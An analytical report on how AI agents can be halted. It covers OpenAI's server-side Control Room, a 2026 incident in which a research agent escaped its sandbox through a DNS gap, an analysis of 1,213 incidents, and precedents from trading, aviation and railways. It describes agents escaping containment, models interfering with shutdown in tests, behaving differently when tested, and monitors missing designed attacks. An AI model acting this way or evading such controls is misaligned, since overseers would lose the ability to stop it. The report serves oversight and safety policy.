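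With this design, researchers don't have to build a stop into every program they write, because the servers refuse the requests. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse requests until it is working again, so an agent that disabled Control Room would cut off its own model. The drawback is that an ordinary fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once. That risk is probably acceptable for research, but it would be harder to accept for a service that people depend on.

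In the 35 seconds before a halt takes full effect, 1,200 agents that each act once every five seconds could take 8,400 more actions. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so a script that an agent has already started could keep copying files. The 35-second figure applies only to research. OpenAI's public services have their own procedures for taking a model offline, so the wholesaler's bookkeeper can't count on the same speed.

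On 20 September an OpenAI research agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking it three minutes later. The job stopped only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

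The 30-minute rule seems to have been written for breaches like an agent reaching the internet from an isolated environment, yet the halt took about five times that long. Most of the delay came after a person had started checking, so faster detection would hardly have helped. If the kill switch failed, moving the halt to the servers makes sense. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

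Goryachev advises companies to run a real test and measure how many minutes pass between an alert and the agent stopping. This would reveal more than OpenAI's two figures because it includes the handover from the people who decide to stop the agent to the system that stops it. Companies should also test outside working hours, when the person with the authority to stop the agent may be asleep.

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the half-hour check. But an automatic halt can't respond to something the monitor misses. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks it had designed, running each one ten times. By Axios' account, the monitor caught eight of the attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none. The test involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the designed attacks may have been harder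 to detect than ordinary misbehaviour. Even so, a company that automated its shutdowns on results like these would still need people to look for what the monitor had missed.

### How 1,213 incidents ended

The companies' accounts cover a few recent cases. Perez classified 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used the database as it stood in May 2026, when it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003, and developed his coding rules on 80 of them.

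Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the remaining 1,400 incidents. They removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the other 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system and whether stopping it had been feasible. If it was feasible but nobody had the means, Perez also recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
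| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop | 32 |

Built-in technical stops accounted for only 13 per cent of the 241 stops, while companies, agencies and courts were responsible for most. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages.

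These figures probably understate how often built-in stops work. When a robot halts before it touches anyone, there is usually nothing to report. The database includes near misses, but Perez accepts that successful stops that go unnoticed are less likely to be included. The 80 per cent of incidents with no stop is therefore a share of publicly reported failures, and the share among all harmful or nearly harmful events could be much lower.

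Stops are also hard to distinguish from late responses. Perez's rules exclude withdrawals that come after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots out of service days after one hit a child does not count as a stop. Yet Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal crash in Tempe does count, even though both decisions may have prevented further collisions.

Agents and other highly autonomous systems were involved in 120 incidents. They were stopped in 32 per cent of these cases, compared with 18 per cent for systems without such autonomy. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm. He can't tell whether it arises because institutions are warier of highly autonomous systems or because those systems pose greater risks.

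That leaves 82 incidents in which nothing stopped an autonomous system. They include the 35 gaps mentioned earlier, 30 technical and five legal.

Perez's totals also imply that, among these systems, unused stops were more common than missing ones. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, so apart from the 30 technical gaps, the other 47 incidents must be cases in which a stop was available and nobody used it. Building more controls would address the technical gaps, but the other incidents call for clearer authority, better information or people more willing to act.

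These numbers warrant caution, especially for software agents. Perez counts self-driving vehicles and patrolling robots as agentic, which is why few of the technical gaps involved software agents like the wholesaler's. The two AI coders also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

The coders' agreement was moderate overall. They gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time on what stopped the system and 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders could agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, although it can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category.

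Perez resolved the disagreements with rules he had fixed before applying them to the full set, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the two systems had agreed, and changed five. These cases were too few and too deliberately chosen to give an error rate, but they show that two AI systems can agree on a wrong answer. The main pattern held when he used only the incidents on which the systems had agreed. Settling the disputed cases the other way would have raised the share of incidents with no stop to about 86 per cent.

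Perez classes only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting political claims into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear case of a system trying to avoid shutdown, and Cruise said its car had been moving to a safer place to stop. But half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few people used software agents, and Perez's data end before the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

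## How AI agents compare with earlier automation

Software agents are too new to have much of an accident record, so older automation is the main guide to how rules for stopping them might develop. When older systems failed seriously, regulators or the companies involved usually took emergency measures within days or months. Industry-wide rules came later, if at all.

### From failure to rule

| Event | First emergency measure | General rule | Years from event to rule |
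| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock market crash, October 1987 | The New York Stock Exchange restricts computerised trading the next day | Market-wide circuit breakers, October 1988 | 1 |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Five-minute pauses in single stocks, June 2010 | Limit Up-Limit Down and lower market-wide thresholds, 2013 | 3 |
| Nagoya crash, April 1994 | French order to modify A310 and A300-600 autopilots, August 1994 | US autopilot standard, April 2006 | 12 |
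| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | FAA warning to pilots, November 2018, then grounding, March 2019 | US aircraft certification law, December 2020 | 2 |
| AI agent incidents, 2026 | OpenAI pauses some of its own training | None by early December 2026 | – |

The financial rules came fairly quickly, probably because exchanges could change their own rules with the SEC's approval. The FAA had to write a standard that suited every manufacturer, and the result applies mostly to new designs. The law passed after the 737 MAX crashes is only partly comparable, because it makes manufacturers tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems such as MCAS but doesn't require that pilots be able to overpower every automatic function.

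Regulators were also slower to act than the 12-year gap after the famous accident suggests. A crew had already struggled against an A300's autopilot in 1985, 21 years before regulators acted.

Five months without a general rule on AI agents is unremarkable by these standards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into four services besides Hugging Face in July, and that the company's largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold in mid-August. California may act first. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation from January.

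The company whose agents caused the July incident also chose the emergency measure and decided when to end it, which is more unusual. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the whole fleet within three days, and Perez points out that it did so before anyone had established the cause. No US agency has a comparable power over AI agents.

### An override without a mandate

People remember the cases in the table partly because rules followed, so the table is weak evidence that visible failures eventually lead to override requirements. A fairer test would also include equally visible failures that produced no rule.

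In August 2009, four people died near San Diego when the accelerator of their Lexus caught on a floor mat. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles, and in 2010 investigators looked into claims that electronic defects were making some of its models accelerate by themselves. KSL's *US agency scraps proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* traces a proposed federal rule to those investigations.

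In April 2012, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, proposed a rule that would have required a brake-throttle override in cars and light trucks with electronic throttles. With this override, the brake takes priority over the accelerator if a driver presses the brake while the accelerator is stuck down. NHTSA wanted drivers to be able to stop the car with an ordinary push on the brake pedal, without having to think of shifting into neutral.

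Carmakers generally supported the aim but disputed the details of the tests. Some drivers objected that they sometimes press both pedals on purpose, such as when changing gear in a manual car. Others doubted that the override would help if the electronics were at fault.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in May 2019. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) explains that the agency saw no need for a requirement because every new light vehicle on the US market had carried the override since the 2018 model year. The Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* (2019) adds that the Trump administration was trying to cut regulation at the time.

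Toyota's failures therefore seem to have helped put an override in every new car, but they did not lead to a legal requirement to fit one. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA withdraws brake throttle override mandate* reports safety advocates' objection that carmakers may have installed the override because they expected a rule, and could now drop it or sell it as an extra. The timing only partly supports this objection. Nearly all manufacturers had already fitted the override to their 2012 models when the proposal appeared, so the proposal itself can't explain most of the change, but the expectation of a rule might, along with lawsuits and worried customers.

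Other failures also did not lead to a mandate. The CFTC withdrew its kill switch proposal eight years after Knight Capital's losses, and London Underground reviewed its passenger alarm after Holland Park and left it unchanged. Visible failures make overrides more likely, but whether regulators make them compulsory seems to depend heavily on whether they think the industry has already done enough.

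AI companies could benefit from the same reasoning, since OpenAI has built a central system for halting its research jobs. The argument would be weaker than it was for cars, because NHTSA had evidence that every new light vehicle had the override, whereas some prominent agents have no documented way to stop them. A tester can also check a brake-throttle override by pressing both pedals on an empty track, but there is no equally simple test for an agent that works through several companies' computers.

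### The five questions compared

The questions from the opening section show where the mechanics differ.

| Question | Emergency stop | Autopilot | Trading system | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What can people stop? | One machine or a marked section | The automatic function, while the aircraft flies on | One firm's waiting orders, or a whole market | The model, program, login, queue or server, each separately |
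| Who may stop it? | Anyone within reach | Either pilot | The firm or the exchange | The user, developer, host or cloud provider, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A danger that someone can see | The pilots' judgement | A measured price fall, or the firm's judgement | Mostly the judgement of the company that supplies or uses it |
| What state does the halt leave? | Hazardous movement has ended | The pilots are flying | Trading or new orders stop, but positions remain | No general definition, and earlier instructions may still run |
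| Who may restart it? | A person who resets the button and then starts the machine | The pilots | The exchange on a timetable, or the firm | Usually the user or developer, with no general rule |

Trading systems are the earlier automation most like AI agents, because both can act faster than people and leave obligations behind. But exchanges have a common rule for reopening the market, and there is no such rule for restarting agents.

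### Several firms, one halt

Railways have long had to stop trains when the person who saw the danger didn't control the brakes. A guard could stop the next train without reaching its driver by clipping explosive charges to the track. Perez notes that the Metropolitan Railway required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry these charges on duty. Later, crews used a simpler device, a wire clipped across both rails. The signalling system then treated that stretch of track as occupied, and the signals protecting it changed to danger without anyone having to decide.

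These methods worked because everyone on the line had to respond to the same signal in the same way. Firms that jointly run an agent have no equivalent. Perez found no law in force that requires them to cooperate to stop it, and none of the laws he examined covers halting an agent through its servers, chips or power supply.

Voluntary cooperation can work for a while. When the Conficker worm began spreading between computers in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A company that loses money by halting an AI agent may be harder to persuade.

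Compulsory rules don't remove the difficulty either, as CME's late trading halts in March 2020 showed. CME did know whom to listen to, though, while Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it in July.

A common stop signal for agents would also have to include proof of who sent it, which a charge on the track did not need to. In one test that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had used its owner's display name.

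### Many copies

Agents often run as many copies of one model, and the copies may work together. Tomašev and colleagues argue that groups of agents could develop abilities that no member has alone. They also warn that responsibility becomes hard to trace in large groups and that central oversight may be impossible. Halting one agent may achieve little if another can take over its task.

Earlier automated systems also existed in many copies. Every 737 MAX carried the same MCAS design, and aviation authorities were able to ground them all because they know which aircraft exist and who operates them. Sometimes copies even make a fault easier to correct. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over a driver-assistance feature by sending them a software update, without taking them off the road.

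A company that hosts a model can reach every user in much the same way, as Anthropic did in June. The comparison does not hold for models that people have downloaded, because nobody has a register of the copies, or for agents that can start other agents, because the number to stop may grow during the halt. Knight Capital had a faulty program on a server it had overlooked, but it had only eight servers to check.

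### What counts as safe

AI agents lack an agreed safe state, but this is a smaller difference from earlier automation than it first appears, because earlier systems had no single safe state either. Chemical engineers define a safe state for each process, and the safe state for an autopilot is an aircraft that the pilots can fly.

A company could also define a safe state for an agent with a narrow job. For the wholesaler's payment agent, it could mean that no program can submit a payment, the bank has frozen the queue, and a named employee has working access and a complete record. That definition is easy to test, but an agent that edits software would need a different one.

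The main difficulty with AI agents is how quickly their jobs can change. Engineers study how a new pipe will affect a refinery's shutdown sequence before it is installed, but a user can connect an agent to another email account in a minute. The existing definition of a safe state may then not cover the most dangerous thing the agent can do.

### Effects that outlast the halt

Trading firms and railways have both faced this problem. Knight Capital ended up with shares it didn't want, and at Lac-Mégantic a train's hand brakes couldn't hold it.

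Exchanges could partly remedy the flash crash by cancelling trades, because they had records of the trades and rules for undoing them. An AI agent's actions, however, may affect a bank, a calendar, a customer's inbox and a supplier's order system, and no single organisation can reverse all of those effects. Delaying payments and messages would help with many of them.

Cutting the power to an AI agent can make the aftermath worse. Perez notes that it may damage the logs people need to work out what the agent did, and that it doesn't remove anything the agent has already sent elsewhere. A plant operator makes a similar mistake by switching off the instruments before the reactor has cooled.

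### Services that depend on the system

Stopping a train can trap the train behind it, and closing a market leaves some people unable to raise cash. Railways limit the disruption with signals, and markets limit it with timed reopenings. An agent that helps run a water supply would be much harder to do without. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity away from a country's desalination plants. People stop the agent, but the plants take days to recover. He argues that the scenario should be taken seriously because a bloom of microorganisms shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

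A broad halt can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The government had good reason to worry about other rigs, but the case shows why it is useful to have the power to stop a single system, account or activity in place before an emergency. For AI agents, the only available control may be one that stops every user's agents at once.

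### An agent that works against the halt

The differences described so far all have close parallels in trading, railways or both, but resistance to shutdown is different in kind. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A train keeps moving after the brakes are applied only because of its momentum, and designers can calculate the braking distance. The tests use artificial situations, and nobody knows how often models would interfere in ordinary use, so the results are no reason to expect resistance from every agent.

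Earlier automation offers partial precedents. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cheated in them, and the malware in the Saudi petrochemical plant targeted its safety controllers. In both cases people had planned the deception, and the law could punish them. An AI agent may itself interfere with people's attempts to stop it, even though nobody intended it to.

This undermines the arithmetic that engineers use for safety systems. The chemical reactor in the earlier example could expect 2,000 years between unprotected events, but only if the cause of the danger left the shutdown alone. Now suppose an agent also becomes dangerous once every ten years, and in half of those cases disables its stop. The interval falls to about 20 years at most, however well the stop performed in tests:

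0.1 per year × 0.5 = 0.05 per year

Testing is also less informative for AI agents than for earlier automation. A valve can't detect that it is being tested, so its test record is a fair guide to how it will behave in an emergency. An AI model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, so a hundred successful trials could show much less than they would for a valve.

Training an agent to accept shutdown may not be enough. If its designers deduct 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command, the agent still gains by ignoring it when finishing the task is worth 1,001 points. Theoretical work that Perez reviews shows that no finite penalty solves this in general, so the stop command would have to take absolute priority over every other goal. Even then, the systems around the agent would have to handle the halt.

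### Why the older methods could work

None of this makes an agent physically powerful, since its model still acts only through ordinary software. If a bank has revoked the agent's login, the bank will refuse the payment whatever the model outputs. A nuclear reactor whose control rods fall when a breaker cuts the power works on the same principle, because the protection depends on the breaker rather than the reactor. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the common, standardised shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants.

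Regular drills should also work well for AI, because much of the delay in stopping agents comes from people, as in OpenAI's slow halt in September. Drills can expose this delay even if the agent takes no part. They can also reveal conflicting plans, as preparing for a test did for the exchanges in 2019. The wholesaler's bookkeeper could learn from a drill, before an emergency, that revoking the agent's login locks her out.

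A staged shutdown suits an AI agent as well as a plant, with the server shut down last so that staff can save its records first. If the agent is spreading to other systems, staff may need to go straight to a broader halt and accept the damage. Plant operators plan for both situations.

The rules for returning aircraft to service may be the most useful precedent. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery incidents, and airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Like the 737 MAX order, the 787 order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. Perez emphasises that the aircraft returned on proof that the risk was gone. That is encouraging for AI, because a regulator could demand evidence that a particular danger has been dealt with even though nobody can fully explain how a large model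 works.

### Why they might not

The older methods were developed for machines that did a known job in a known place. Engineers could list most of the ways a conveyor might injure someone, and the list would still be roughly right ten years later. An AI agent's abilities can change with a new model or tool, so a drill from last month may have tested a substantially different system.

Regulators had already run into this problem with cars. The second part of the 2012 proposal would have required electronic throttles to return to idle when the driver released the pedal or a connection failed. NHTSA dropped this requirement because the throttle had become so integrated with the car's other software that regulating it separately was impractical. The agency also couldn't settle how much a car's idle might vary during a test. Defining "safe" for a general-purpose agent will be much harder than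 defining "idle" for a car, which NHTSA struggled to do despite decades of experience.

External controls also block only the actions they cover. Revoking a bank login stops a payment agent, but an agent that can write programs, open accounts and delegate work may be able to act in ways its owner doesn't know about. More useful agents tend to need more of these abilities.

Of the practices used with earlier automation, proving that a system is safe to restart may be the hardest to apply to AI agents. Anthropic could test its new filter against the bypass that worried the government in June, but passing that test could not rule out other bypasses. Airlines also have their own engineers and flight data, which they can use to challenge a manufacturer. Most companies that use agents can't inspect the model and have to rely on its developer. The developer may in turn rely on AI. Perez quotes a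 warning in Anthropic's safety policy that future systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments while being able to obscure the evidence.

These objections are strongest for agents that have wide access and can start or instruct other agents. The payment agent needs only one bank login and a list of invoices, so the older methods should work nearly as well for it as they do for a trading system. Companies can make other agents more like the payment agent by giving each one its own login, a fixed list of services and no power to create further agents. The companies would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, much as railways and factories accepted slower operation so that they could stop their machines.
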